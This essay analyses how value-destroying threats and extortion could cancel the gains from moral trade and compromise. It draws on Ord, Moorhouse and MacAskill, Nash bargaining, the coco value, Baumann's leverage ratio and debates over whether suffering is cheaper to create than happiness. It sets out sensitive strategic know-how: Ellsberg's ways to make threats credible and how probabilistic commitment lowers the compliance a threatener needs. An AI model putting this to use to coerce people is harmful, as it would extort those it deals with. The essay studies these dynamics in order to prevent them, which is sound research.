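# Threats, extortion and conflict as a limit on the gains from moral compromise

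## What are value-destroying threats, and how could they undo the gains from compromise?

People who disagree about what is good can often do better by making a deal than by fighting or going their separate ways. One side gives up something that matters little to it but a great deal to the other side, and gets something else in return. The gains from compromise are how much better each side does, by its own standards, than it would have done by acting alone. Some philosophers place great hope in these gains because they would allow a world of lasting moral disagreement to turn out well by most people's standards.

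Moral disagreement also makes threats possible, because anyone who knows what another party finds terrible can threaten to bring it about unless that party gives in. A threat is value-destroying when making it, obeying it or carrying it out leaves the world worse by the target's standards than it would have been without the threatener. If such threats became common, they could wipe out the gains from compromise, and on some moral views the outcome could be worse than an empty universe.

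### The hopeful case

Moral trade is an exchange that at least one party makes to improve the world by its own moral standards. *Moral Trade*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2015), gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how animals suffer in the meat industry. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, quite likes vegetarian food, and thinks animals do not matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and that Victoria, who used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities, will give 1 percent of her income. Paul accepts a small inconvenience to send several hundred extra dollars a year to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum.

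Even people who flatly oppose each other can make deals. In another of Ord's cases, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two gifts would largely cancel out, so they both give to Oxfam instead, which each considers a good cause. As with Victoria and Paul, each party compares the deal with a fallback point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. Either can walk away no worse off than before they talked.

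In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) applies this reasoning to a struggle over the whole future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to remove most of the suffering in them, even if that means losing most of the habitat. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning outright, and victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, each can expect 50 from a fight. But if the welfarists offered to remove only the animals that the ecologists care least about, such as insects on which no larger animals depend, and to keep some examples of everything else, both sides might get 60 for certain.

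The extra ten points arise because each side cares much more about some things than others and loses little by giving up the rest. An agent with increasing returns would rather gamble. If value grows with the square of the matter the agent controls, half the matter yields only a quarter of the value, while a fair coin toss for all of it yields half the value on average. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. According to the essay, a settlement of this kind reflects power rather than fairness, so the side with the better chance of winning a fight gets more.

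*Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) gives an example of moral compromise on the scale of galaxies. Suppose most people hold ordinary moral views, which a familiar kind of flourishing society would satisfy almost completely, while a small group holds total utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its kind of utopia, and the minority could have all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine, and the minority might manage this even if it were very small.

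The split depends on how the two groups value resources. The utilitarians have linear values, so twice the resources, well used, produce twice the value, without limit. The majority's values are bounded, or nearly so. Bounded values cap total goodness, total badness or both, and one galaxy takes the majority most of the way to its cap on goodness. Two groups with linear values would have much less to offer each other, because each would lose a full galaxy's worth of value for every galaxy it gave up. They could still gain if some use of a galaxy served both, such as a society of beings who are both very happy and very wise, but according to the Forethought essay, the best uses on two such views are unlikely to overlap much.

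### Alice and Bob

Ord recognised that someone who gives animals no moral weight might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He did not expect this to make moral trade harmful on balance, because people who saw that their offers were making things worse would stop making them. That answer is reasonable when the victim has to make the first offer, but it does not address someone who comes to the victim with a demand.

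Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example of that kind in the Forethought essay. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice commits to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he does not value at all. Bob made no offer and cannot opt out. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. Victoria, by contrast, loses nothing when Paul proposes a deal she dislikes.

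A threat is a conditional commitment to make another party worse off unless it complies. Reichberg and Syse, in *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, describe it as a cross between a promise and an order, and use a borrowed example to distinguish it from a warning. A dancer who tells his partner that he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time is warning her, but if he says he will do it on purpose, he is threatening her. Extortion is the narrower practice of getting concessions by threatening harm that the threatener would have no reason to do if it gave no leverage. If Alice seeks concessions from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals, and her only reason to mistreat them is that he cannot bear it, she is extorting him. A shopkeeper who threatens to call the police on a thief is not extorting the thief, because the shopkeeper has other reasons to call them.

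A threat is credible to the extent that the target believes the threatener will carry it out if refused. Reichberg and Syse cite the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that a threatener must appear to prefer not to carry out the penalty, since otherwise the target will expect the harm whatever it does and see no reason to comply. So it helps Alice that she takes no pleasure in cruelty. Yet once Bob has refused, mistreating the animals would only leave her worse off, and Bob knows this, which gives him reason to doubt her threat.

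Alice's threat would be far more believable if she could bind herself to carry it out. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would remove one of the main obstacles to moral trade. But Alice could use the same kind of contract to commit to her threat. In a short summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill describes groups that bind themselves, or alter their own motives, so that they will produce what others regard as bad unless those others pay.

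Alice could also threaten to destroy something that Bob loves, or to withhold something that he wants. In a note to the essay in *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats these threats as lesser worries, because threatening a specific harm generally gives more leverage for the same sacrifice by the threatener. He concedes that the law today offers far less protection against threats merely to withhold a large good.

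### Three ways to lose

If Bob refuses, Alice may carry out the threat, and do what he most wanted to prevent because he wanted to prevent it. If he pays, no animal suffers, but part of what he would have spent on his own ideals goes to uses he thinks worthless. His remaining option is to spend resources on protection, either by monitoring Alice or by building defences that no one would need in a world without threats.

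Giving in to a threat, suffering it, or protecting against it can each wipe out the gains from compromise. Suppose, with invented numbers on Tomasik's scale, that a deal has raised Bob from 50 to 60. Alice then threatens harm that Bob counts as a loss of 30, and demands resources worth 15 to him. If he gives in, he has 45. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he has 30. If complete protection takes resources worth 12 to him, he has 48. Protection is his best option, but it still leaves him with less than the 50 he could expect without a deal.

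This comparison is misleading if Alice could have made the same threat without trading with Bob. He should then compare a world with both the deal and the threat to a world with the threat alone, and the deal may still be worth having. The worry is strongest when trade and threats depend on the same things, as they often do. Both require contact between the parties, some knowledge of what each cares about, and a way to make commitments binding.

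The three losses also differ in kind. Bob's payment to Alice is a transfer, which is bad by his standards and good by hers. When Alice carries out a threat or Bob builds a defence, this uses up resources in a way that neither of them wanted for its own sake.

Executed threats are worst according to suffering-focused values, which give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness or other goods. On such views, the Forethought essay argues, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. Extortion can also ruin one side even if no threats are executed. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they would pay extorters without extorting anyone themselves, and could lose most of what they own. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is worth trying hard to prevent value-destroying threats even if this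 requires some sacrifice, though they do not estimate how much.

### Telling a threat from an offer

The structure of the bargain gives little help to anyone who wants to allow moral trade but forbid what Alice does. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Once Alice has made her threat, both she and Bob do better if he pays her something than if she carries it out, and they can haggle over the sum like a buyer and a seller. Bob gains from the deal only if the comparison starts after the threat, because paying leaves him worse off than he was before it.

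Philosophers call the point of comparison the baseline, an idea that comes from Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes a common way to apply it. Every conditional proposal has two branches, one for each choice the recipient might make. The test compares the branch the recipient likes less with the baseline, which for Nozick is the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The proposal is a threat if that branch leaves the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer otherwise.

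A robber who demands a passer-by's valuables is clearly making a threat. The outcome she likes less is keeping her valuables and being hurt, whereas people normally keep their valuables and come to no harm. A travel agent who will provide a holiday only to customers who pay for it is making an offer, since it is normal not to get a free holiday.

In a disputed case from Nozick, a slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does something he specifies. Kiener, in *Coercion*, distinguishes two baselines for judging this proposal. On the statistical baseline, which is what usually happens, the owner is making an offer, because the slave can expect a beating anyway. On the moral baseline, which is what ought to happen, he is making a threat, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick answered that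 when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers, here the moral one, which makes the proposal a threat.

Other philosophers have objected to the rule, though few would dispute the verdict. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case, not only those where the baselines diverge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that customers would prefer free electricity, so Gorr's rule would count an electricity company's ordinary warning that it will cut off people who do not pay as a coercive threat. Alan Wertheimer always used a moral baseline, so for him a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, often by violating his rights. David Zimmerman looked at what the proposer is already doing to the recipient. For example, an employer who offers very low wages to a destitute man on an island may be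 coercing him if the employer is also stopping him from building a boat.

Wertheimer's test is probably the most natural one in a society that agrees about rights, but Alice and Bob disagree about them. Bob may think that animals have a right not to be treated cruelly. Alice denies this, and she can add that the animals are not Bob's, so she would not be violating his rights either. To apply a moral baseline, they would have to settle this dispute, and they were bargaining because they could not.

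The statistical baseline avoids that problem but creates another, because Alice can change what is normal. Like Ord's opportunistic meat-eater, but on a larger scale, she could run a cruel farm for ten years and then offer to close it for a fee. Measured against those ten years, her proposal to Bob would count as an offer rather than a threat.

The definition of extortion given earlier depends instead on whether Alice would do the harm if Bob did not care about it. This classifies the farm case correctly, but applying it requires knowing Alice's motives, which she has good reason to hide. Ord found a similar difficulty in honest trades and called it a problem of counterfactual trust. For example, Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have given up meat without the deal, and Paul himself may not be sure. Anyone building an artificial agent that ignores extortion has to specify what would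 have happened otherwise precisely enough for a machine to use.

### A thin literature

Moorhouse and MacAskill say that very little has been written publicly about value-destroying threats, and that they have not looked deeply into the matter themselves. MacAskill points to only two existing discussions, Jesse Clifton's preface to a research agenda on cooperation and conflict and Tobias Baumann's proposal for surrogate goals, which are added to draw threats away from what an agent really cares about. Reichberg and Syse note that in the older field of the ethics of war, too, writers have said little about threats outside nuclear deterrence.

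Part of the reason is that researchers hesitate to publish, because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Nick Bostrom's paper *Information Hazards* calls this general kind of risk an information hazard, meaning a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. An account of what a group fears most and how to make a commitment believable would be as useful to an extortionist as to the group's defenders.

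Caution about discussing threats publicly has drawbacks, since arguments that circulate privately meet fewer critics and people cannot guard against dangers that nobody has explained to them. Very basic questions remain open. *Research priorities for preventing threats* asks how much of the expected harm comes from extortion and how much from threats of retaliation, and whether humans or advanced AI systems would make most of the threats. It also asks whether threats are the most likely route to a very bad future, or whether serious threats are too unlikely to be the main concern.

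## How much bargaining power does the ability to do harm give?

Tobias Baumann's essay *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* uses an example with money to consider how much Alice can get out of Bob by threatening him. They each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

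The same arithmetic applies to moral stakes if we measure a harm by the most Bob would pay to prevent it. If he would pay up to $10,000 to stop Alice from mistreating a herd of cattle, her ability to mistreat them gives her as much bargaining power over him as the button does.

### When a threat pays

If Bob pays, Alice gains $1,000. If he refuses and she backs down, she ends up where she started. If he refuses and she presses the button, she loses $500. So a threat pays on average when the chance of compliance times the demand exceeds the chance of refusal and execution times the cost of carrying it out:

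p × D > (1 − p) × q × C

Here p is the chance that the target complies, D is the demand, q is the chance that the threatener carries out the threat if the target refuses, and C is what the threatener loses by carrying it out.

If Alice is certain to press the button when Bob refuses, she profits on average as long as the chance that he pays is above one in three. If pressing it cost her $5,000, the chance would have to be above five in six. The inequality ignores what people lose just by making a threat, through preparation or damage to their reputation. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, large losses of this kind make extortion less attractive, but they may also lead the people who still go ahead to make bigger threats and demands.

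Bob's decision depends on how likely he thinks Alice is to press the button. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), from a 1959 lecture by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, describes a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) uses the term critical risk for the probability of an enemy nuclear strike at which a government would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. For a victim of blackmail, the critical risk is the chance of punishment above which it is better to comply. It equals the loss from complying divided by the loss from punishment.

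Bob's critical risk is $1,000 divided by $10,000, or 10 percent. It would be 0.1 percent if Alice asked for $10 and 90 percent if she asked for $9,000.

A bank robbery in December 1958 shows how low a critical risk can be. Tim Harford's column *The art of blackmail* (InvestSMART, 2013) describes an old woman who put a glass of clear liquid on the counter with a note saying it was acid. Her glass turned out to hold tap water when she was arrested at a second robbery, but the first teller handed over a bagful of cash. The teller might have reasoned that throwing the liquid would only get her a longer sentence. But the money belonged to the bank, so the teller lost almost nothing by complying, and even a small chance of injury was reason enough to do so.

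Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat believable when the punishment would also hurt the person threatening it. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something that he will forfeit if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear to be irrational (which is easiest for someone who really is). With any of these methods, Alice only has to make Bob think that there is more than a 10 percent chance that she will press the button.

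The leverage ratio, which Baumann calls the threat ratio, is the harm a threat would do to the target divided by what carrying it out would cost the threatener. For Alice's button it is 10,000 divided by 500, or 20. The ratio becomes especially important if Alice can commit to pressing the button with a set probability after a refusal. Suppose she sets that probability just above Bob's critical risk of 10 percent. A refusal would then cost her about $50 on average, so she would expect to gain from the threat even if Bob had only a 5 percent chance of giving in. A larger demand would not change the chance of compliance she needs, because it would raise Bob's critical risk, and with it her expected cost from a refusal, in the same proportion as her gain. The chance she needs is always 1 divided by the sum of 1 and the leverage ratio, so at a ratio of 1 it would be 50 percent.

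Baumann suggests that extortion works well only if the leverage ratio is above 1, the threatener stands to gain more than he could lose, and giving in would hurt the target less than half as much as the executed threat. These are rules of thumb. If Alice could bind herself to a gamble, she could benefit from demanding $400 even though pressing the button costs her $500. Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* that the harm a threat would do to the threatener need not matter much, provided the target believes the threat. If Bob were certain that Alice would press the button, he would have no reason to care what it cost her.

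### How threats move the fallback point

We have not yet explained why Alice asks for $1,000 rather than $8,000. Theories of bargaining address this by starting from the fallback point. In the best-known theory, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over that point. A party with a better fallback gets more, because it has less to lose if the talks fail.

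Nash's 1950 theory took the fallback point as given, but *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) lets the parties choose it. Each party first chooses a threat, meaning what it will do if they fail to agree. The two threats determine the fallback point, and the parties then divide the gains over that point by the 1950 rule. Both know how they will divide the gains, so each picks the threat that will get it the best final deal. In the model they always reach a deal, so neither carries out its threat, but the threats determine the terms.

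The mathematics is simplest when payoffs are transferable, which means that the parties can pay each other and that a dollar lost by one is worth the same as a dollar gained by the other. They then do best to take whatever actions produce the largest joint total, V, and split the gain over the fallback point equally. If the fallback point gives Alice a and Bob b, Alice ends up with

a + (V − a − b)/2 = V/2 + (a − b)/2

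and Bob ends up with V/2 − (a − b)/2. Threats do not change V, so Alice wants the largest possible lead over Bob at the fallback point, and Bob wants to keep her lead small. She would accept a fallback that was $500 worse for her if it was more than $500 worse for him.

The game theorists Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. Imagine a game in which Alice and Bob each try to maximise their lead over the other. Alice gets half the largest joint total plus half the lead she can guarantee herself on average in that game, whatever Bob does, and Bob gets the rest. Kalai and Kalai showed in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited* (2013) that Nash's theory and all the other major theories in which the parties choose their threats give this same answer when payoffs are transferable.

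A shorter paper with almost the same title, Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), gives the example of two hot-dog sellers. There are 80 customers at the airport and 200 at the beach, and sellers who go to the same place share the customers equally. One seller makes $3 per customer and the other $1. If they act alone, both go to the beach, where the better seller makes $300 and the weaker one $100. Together they would make the most, $680, if the better seller went to the beach and the weaker one to the airport.

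The weaker seller can limit the better seller's lead to $200 by crowding the beach. The coco value gives the better seller $440 ($340 plus $100) and the weaker one $240 ($340 minus $100). In practice, the better seller would earn $600 at the beach and pay the other $160 to stay away. This looks like ordinary business, and few people would call it extortion.

### What Alice's button is worth

Alice and Bob keep $20,000 between them if nobody presses the button. If Alice presses it, she has $9,500 and Bob has nothing, so her lead is $9,500. If she doesn't, her lead is zero. The coco value gives Alice half of the $20,000 plus half of the $9,500 lead, or $14,750, and gives Bob the remaining $5,250. Alice therefore gains $4,750 from being able to press the button, even though she never presses it. That is nearly half of what Bob owned and almost five times what she asked for in Baumann's example.

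When only Alice has a button, the transfer is half the difference between the harm to Bob and the cost to her. It is zero if the cost is at least as great as the harm.

| Cost to Alice | Harm to Bob | Leverage ratio | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | no limit | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| $500 | $10,000 | 20 | $14,750 | $5,250 |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | 2 | $12,500 | $7,500 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
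| $500 | $2,000 | 4 | $10,750 | $9,250 |

A threat with a higher leverage ratio can earn a smaller payment. Destroying $2,000 at a cost of $500 has twice the leverage ratio of destroying $10,000 at a cost of $5,000, but it earns Alice $750 instead of $2,500. If she could scale up a threat with a ratio of 20, every extra dollar of cost would add $9.50 to the payment, so on this theory she should choose the largest threat she can. Baumann doubts that extorters would always do this, because a bigger threat is more expensive to carry out. That expense matters only if the talks might fail, which Nash's model rules out.

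Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, argue that a solution should depend on what a threat costs the threatener. In one of their examples, two players can get $1 each, but the first can reduce the second's payoff to zero at no cost to herself. The coco value gives her $1.50 and him $0.50. In another example, doing so would leave her with a loss of $100, and the coco value gives them $1 each. An older method, based only on what each player could secure against an opponent trying to hurt them, gives her $1.50 in both cases.

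Now suppose Bob also has a button, which would destroy all of Alice's money and cost him $500. If only one of them pressed a button, that person would lead by $9,500. If both did, they would each end up $500 in debt, and neither would lead. Each therefore threatens to press, the threats cancel out, and the coco value is $10,000 each. There is no longer a transfer, but the fallback point is worse, because a breakdown in the talks would destroy $21,000, up from $10,500 when only Alice had a button.

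A weaker counterthreat changes the coco value surprisingly little. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob has a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and cost him $1,000. If he is certain to press it in retaliation, carrying out Alice's threat would cost her $2,500 and him $11,000, and the leverage ratio falls from 20 to 4.4. If Alice is also certain to carry out her threat, the chance of compliance she needs to justify demanding $1,000 rises from a third to about 71 percent. The coco value still gives her $14,250. The counterthreat therefore deters Alice much more if she is unsure whether Bob will give in than if she is sure of a deal.

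Ordinary blackmailers face a counterthreat as well. In an InvestSMART column, Harford cites the judge Richard Posner's point that victims who are not criminals themselves can go to the police, and have nothing to lose by doing so once their secret is out.

### Audiences, predictions and more players

Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that their solution requires binding agreements, side payments and risk-neutral players. Without side payments, the power to do harm may bring no gain. In an example from Baumann, Bob has a PhD instead of money, and Alice has a button that would annul the PhD and erase his memory of it. She could do him great harm, but he has nothing she wants.

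If Bob pays Alice, others who see it may decide to threaten him too. If paying her $1,000 led to further demands that cost him $4,000, his critical risk would be 50 percent instead of 10. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a target can deliberately create a similar effect by announcing that it never pays, because it would then also lose credibility by giving in. It is less clear how carrying out a threat affects Alice's reputation, since it makes her next threat more believable but also puts off people who might have traded with her.

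Extorters can also threaten a person's reputation. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo) models an employer who deals with one worker after another. The workers can tell each other if the employer cheats, which gives the employer a reason to be honest. But a worker can also shirk and then demand pay by threatening to report falsely that the employer cheated. In the model, such threats can completely undermine cooperation, although investigating how hard the workers tried can restore some of it.

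Being better at predicting the other side may not be an advantage. If Alice foresees that Bob will refuse, she has no reason to threaten him, but if Bob foresees that Alice will carry out her threat if he refuses, he has a reason to give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even for two agents that can read each other's source code. If only one side can predict the other, the side that can't may do better, because it can commit itself and rely on the other side to notice.

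In another version of the example in the same essay, Alice's button would take $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob. If they did not help each other, she could extort each of them separately. If they all retaliated together, she would have less to gain from threatening any one of them and just as much to lose. Threatening all ten at once might also fail, because each could hope that the others would pay, and anyone who did pay might suffer anyway if someone else refused. If Alice shared some of her victims' values, carrying out the threat would also be worse for her.

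Several extorters might also threaten Bob. He could not satisfy all of them, so one would be more likely to carry out a threat, but he would also have more reason to refuse them all. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, extend the theory of the coco value to any number of players. In their theory, too, the value of a player's position depends partly on the losses the player could inflict on others.

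### Paying people to invent worse harms

Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that if people expected to settle their disputes at the coco value, they would have a reason to invent new ways to hurt each other. Suppose someone gains the ability to do something that they don't care about but that an opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid. In a two-player game, this should let them demand $500, even if they never intend to do it.

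Searching for such harms would use up resources even if nobody carried out a threat. Alice would have reason to spend up to $4,750 to get her button, and Bob would have reason to spend just as much to stop her. How bad these harms could become depends partly on how many resources it takes to create things that others find terrible.

Diffractor objects that Alice chooses pressing the button as her fallback only because she expects Bob to yield. If the talks failed, pressing it would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, and she would regret her choice. Diffractor tentatively suggests a fallback in which each party does what is best for itself given what the other is doing. Alice would then leave the button alone, and she and Bob would keep $10,000 each. Bargaining rules like this have other difficulties, such as how to choose when several fallbacks meet the condition.

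One reader replied to Diffractor that agents who choose their whole policy in advance may have good reason to choose the harsh fallback, because that policy gets them the better deal. The law professor Einer Elhauge makes a related point about threats like Alice's, which he calls contrived. He says they can still be credible because making the threat strongly influences whether the person takes the threatened action.

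I find these replies persuasive as far as credibility goes,

 but Alice's power still depends on what she expects Bob to do. If she knew that he would refuse whatever happened, the button would be worth nothing to her. If she could bind herself before he did, she might demand $9,900, and he would do better to pay than to lose everything. The coco value puts the payment between these extremes because Nash's model gives neither side a head start.

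A rule that gives Alice nothing for her button also has a drawback. Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value from five axioms, one of which is that gaining an option never lowers what a player gets. Diffractor would drop this axiom, and gives the example of two drivers heading straight at each other. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. He would do worse if he could swerve too.

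Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom with the example of two neighbours who share a lawn. Whoever waters it gains 1, and the other gains 5. Under the coco value, the neighbour who gains 5 pays the other 2, so each ends up with 3, even if one neighbour's sprinkler is broken. Under Diffractor's alternative, the neighbour with the working sprinkler would get only 1, because she would water the lawn even if the talks failed. The other would get 5, so each neighbour would have a reason to break their own sprinkler before the talks.

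## Is it cheaper to create bad things than good ones?

In Baumann's example, Alice could spend $500 to destroy $10,000. Whether threats over moral values could be as lopsided depends on how much harm a given amount of resources can do, compared with how much good. People who say that bad things take fewer resources to create than good ones might mean that destroying something good takes fewer resources than making it, that the same resources could produce more intense suffering than happiness, or that suffering matters more than equally intense happiness. Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the others.

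### Destroying good things

A house that took a year to build can burn down in an hour, and societies may be similarly fragile. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future could be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. In one example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. If the third score were 0.98 instead, the product would be about 0.69, so anyone who could lower that one factor to 0.03 could destroy 97 percent of the value.

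However, nothing in this model has a value below zero. Destroying every good thing in a galaxy leaves it empty, and a galaxy devoted to something terrible would be worse than an empty one. The model therefore gives a reason to think that good things are easy to lose, but not that terrible things are easy to make.

### The badness ratio

To compare terrible things with good ones, suppose that one unit of resources can produce at most H units of happiness or D units of suffering, where a unit of each is equally intense. Suppose also that a moral view gives a unit of suffering w times the weight of a unit of happiness. The badness ratio, k, is the disvalue that one unit of resources can create at worst, divided by the value it can create at best:

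k = w × D / H

A symmetric hedonist cares only about happiness and suffering and weights them equally. If she also thinks resources can produce as much of one as of the other, her k is 1. A suffering-focused view that gives suffering, say, 100 times the weight of happiness has a k of 100 on the same assumption about resources. MacAskill estimates that, allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right, bad things like suffering should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things like happiness.

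| Moral view | w | D / H | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric hedonist | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Symmetric hedonist who thinks suffering is 100 times cheaper to produce | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| MacAskill's estimated weight | 4 to 10 | 1 | 4 to 10 |
| Suffering-focused | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Suffering-focused, with suffering 100 times cheaper to produce | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

The second and fourth rows have the same k for different reasons. The Forethought essay points out that bads could outweigh goods simply by taking far fewer resources to create. A classical utilitarian who believed this would have as much to fear from a threat as someone with a suffering-focused view who did not.

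These figures assume linear values. If values are bounded, k can rise as a society gets richer, because each extra unit of resources adds less good than the last but may still do as much harm as before.

### The argument that pleasure and pain cost the same

Carl Shulman argued in the essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) that D and H are probably equal. He measured resources in energy and asked how much pleasure or pain a maximally efficient system could produce per joule. By default, he expected the two amounts to be the same "by symmetry".

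This seems to conflict with ordinary experience. In *Pain and Unintelligent Design*, the philosopher Colin McGinn observes that nobody would rather die than forgo an orgasm, but pain can make people want to die. He finds the difference puzzling, since animals eat berries without needing ecstasy as a reward and could presumably learn to avoid fire without agony.

Shulman's explanation is that an animal loses far more offspring through a fatal injury than it can gain from a single act of sex. If the strength of feelings evolved roughly in proportion to these stakes, the worst pains would be stronger than the best pleasures. But this asymmetry reflects the dangers and opportunities that animals happened to face, and someone designing a mind from scratch would not have to copy it. Shulman saw no obstacle to pleasures much more intense than any that humans have felt, and no obvious reason for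 pain to be stronger than pleasure in a designed mind.

The argument provides a starting assumption, which any good reason to expect a difference could overturn. It also relies on an account of evolution that is far from settled. In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik offers several speculative explanations of why animals have both kinds of feeling and admits to being very confused about the question.

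### Why assume symmetry?

Magnus Vinding replies to Shulman in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. Vinding accepts most of the evolutionary account. He considers the objection that a few very successful ancestors had huge numbers of children, so large gains might have mattered more than large losses. He answers that this kind of success takes repeated effort, while dying once ends any chance of having more children.

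He mainly asks why anyone should expect symmetry. Perhaps animals act to satisfy cravings and needs, and what we call pleasure is relief from them. Some followers of Epicurus held that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. On that view, no state is as far above neutral as the worst suffering is below it. If happiness had no positive value, even the best use of resources could create none, and k would have no upper limit.

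The philosopher Ole Martin Moen defends the opposite view in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, arguing that pleasure and pain are two sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. That would make it meaningful to compare them, but it would not show that the dimension extends equally far in both directions, or that a step in either direction takes the same resources. Shulman's argument needs something like the latter.

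Vinding adds that intense suffering seems to have helped animals compete, so it might persist in a highly competitive future, even one with advanced technology. This is a reason to expect more suffering than Shulman's argument might suggest. But it does little to show that D is larger, because D and H describe the most that resources could produce, whatever competition favours.

Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question is clear enough to answer. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. We could call the units of fear and pride "fearons" and "pridons", but we would still have no idea how many fearons equal one pridon. One proposal in the academic literature is to count the smallest differences in feeling that a subject can notice. Knutsson replies that a system could contain a great many tiny differences without seeming to suffer especially badly.

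He also points out that efficiency is different from intensity. The system that produces the most pleasure per joule might do so through many mild experiences, so Shulman could be right about the totals even if the worst pain were far more intense than the best pleasure. Shulman's comparison also leaves out the resources needed to develop the systems, which might differ between pleasure and pain.

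Part of the objection about units doesn't affect the badness ratio, k. If we made the unit of suffering half as large, the same resources would produce twice as many units, each with half the weight, so k would stay the same. The ratio requires only that a moral view can compare the best and worst uses of resources. The choice of units does affect how we describe a disagreement. Suppose we call a pain and a pleasure equal whenever a person thinks that one exactly makes up for the other. Then w is 1 for that person by definition, and any asymmetry has to appear in D / H.

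### How people and animals weigh pain against pleasure

Choices between pain and pleasure are hard to interpret for the same reason. Someone who turns down a week of joy because it comes with an hour of agony may feel the agony more intensely than the joy, or may give it more weight at the same intensity. Her choice reflects only the combination of intensity and weight. She is also choosing within the range of feelings that evolution gave her, which Shulman considers a poor guide to what is possible.

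In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, David Althaus proposes a way to measure the trade-off. People imagine a new world with X humans living in a utopia and 100 others in extreme suffering, and give the smallest X for which they would create it. An answer of 10,000 would mean it takes 100 utopian lives to make up for one terrible life. This ratio is not a value of k, because one kind of life might use more resources than the other.

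Althaus warns that people's answers about how much happiness would make up for suffering may depend heavily on the example. His imaginary respondent Anna would accept a minute of torture only for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for one hour of flourishing. No single exchange rate between suffering and happiness fits both answers.

Existing surveys also have problems. A commenter in the online discussion *The psychology of population ethics* notes that participants in one set of studies gave more weight to suffering than to happiness, but also thought it good to create neutral lives, and sometimes good to add unhappy lives if this raised average happiness. Anyone who adopts their weighting of suffering has to explain why we should trust that intuition and not the others.

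Evidence from animals suggests that pleasure and pain differ, but it doesn't quantify the difference. In *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, Shriver argues from neuroscience that they are distinct types of experience that contribute to welfare in very different ways, contrary to Moen's view that they lie on a single dimension. Like the human surveys, this research describes evolved brains.

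*Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* gives some support to Shulman. Based partly on a pilot study in which people ranked and compared their most extreme experiences, it concludes that the most intense pains are orders of magnitude worse than mild ones, and that the same holds symmetrically for pleasures. People who have felt both pain and pleasure unusually strongly may still disagree about what this implies. Vinding quotes the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, who gives suffering priority even when the happiness seems clearly more intense. Shulman's argument does not address that judgement, because it is only about w. But the judgement rests on introspection, and few people have come close to either extreme.

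Shulman's supporters might say that evolution has biased our moral judgements against symmetry. Vinding answers that evolution may also have biased us the other way, because creatures that evolved to survive have a motive to believe that happiness makes up for suffering.

### Suffering that nothing could outweigh

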